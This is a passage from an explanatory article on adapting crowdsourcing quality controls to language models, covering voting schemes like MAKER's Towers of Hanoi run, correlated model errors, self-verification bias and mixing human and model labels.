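4. It makes that move and starts again with the new position.

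The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and *k* was three. If each call is right with probability *p* and the calls are independent, the chance that the correct answer is the first to get *k* votes ahead is at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

Suppose that *p* is 99.8%. Without votes, the model would almost certainly make a mistake within a few thousand moves. With a lead of two votes, the chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake is about 1.5%. A lead of three raises that chance to about 99%, using just over three calls per move, because the larger lead cuts the error rate at each step by a factor of about 500.

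The rule would also have helped with crowd work. In a job of 36 tasks whose workers are right 90% of the time, requiring a lead of three raises the chance of getting the whole job right from 73% under *TurKit*'s first-to-three rule to 95%, with about 15 more answers in total.

The calculation fails if the model has a consistent blind spot. Suppose it gives the same wrong move 60% of the time in one position of the disks. The vote then picks the right move in that position only about 23% of the time, so the chance of finishing the puzzle falls from 99% to about 23%. Ten such positions would make success practically impossible. MAKER's success therefore shows that GPT-4.1 mini had few or no such blind spots in this puzzle.

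The Towers of Hanoi suits the method unusually well. The position of the disks contains all the information needed for the next call, so no context gets lost. The strategy is in the prompt, so no model has to split the job. Each position has only one right move, so a program can compare answers exactly. This removes two of the three places where a crowd job can fail and leaves only slips, which voting corrects.

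Meyerson and colleagues say they deliberately focused on execution, meaning carrying out steps that are already known. Ordinary code can solve the puzzle in a few lines, so the achievement is the reliability. Planning a road trip or writing a film review has no such list of steps, so the same program could start from a bad plan, and voting on its parts would not fix it.

### Quality controls designed for people

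Requesters who switch to models can drop several safeguards. Bonuses, quotas, micro-breaks and minimum completion times address motivation or fatigue, which models don't have. Attention checks are also unnecessary because models don't skim.

Test questions are more useful when a model does the work, because each result applies to every copy of the model. A requester learns only a little about a human worker from ten questions, and that worker may leave the same day. Testing a model on 500 questions will measure an accuracy of about 90% to within roughly three percentage points. The requester has to write new questions, because published ones may have been in the model's training data, and has to test again whenever the developer replaces the model.

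Models also need checks by ordinary software, and they need some of them more than people do. A web form prevents a worker from submitting an answer in the wrong format, but a model's reply can take any form. In *MASLab* (2025), formatting mistakes left AgentVerse, a system running on a small open model, without a usable answer in more than half of its failures on two tests and in about 22% on a third. (The figures for the third test add up to 102%, so one is slightly wrong.) A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but a program can catch them all and ask the model again, as MAKER does.

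Soylent's rule that nobody may verify their own rewrite also still applies, but for a different reason. Human workers have a financial incentive to vote for their own work. That incentive doesn't apply to models, but Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for capability. Using one model to write and a copy of it to check therefore roughly recreates the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise recommend building checks into the structure of the workflow, because models have trouble validating their own output.

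Agreement between workers is the control most likely to mislead. Suppose a misconception makes a model choose the wrong one of two options 95% of the time. Six copies of the model, the number of workers that AutoMan hires first, will all choose the wrong option about 74% of the time, and AutoMan will then report it with 95% confidence. Dawid and Skene's method would also fail, since it would give more weight to four related models that share a mistake than to an unrelated model that is right.

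Keeping some people in the panel can improve accuracy even when a model is more accurate than they are. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) reports an experiment in which 415 Mechanical Turk workers labelled 3,177 pieces of text from scientific articles, with about 40 labels each. The best way of combining their labels was 81.5% accurate, and GPT-4 alone was 83.6% accurate. Adding GPT-4's labels to the crowd's raised accuracy to 87.5%, because the two were good at different things. Only two of the eight ways of combining labels produced such a gain, so the requester still has to choose the method well. Current models are much better than GPT-4, and people would add less now if these models also get right the text that only the crowd labelled correctly before. For their labels to help, the workers would also have to do the task without a chatbot.
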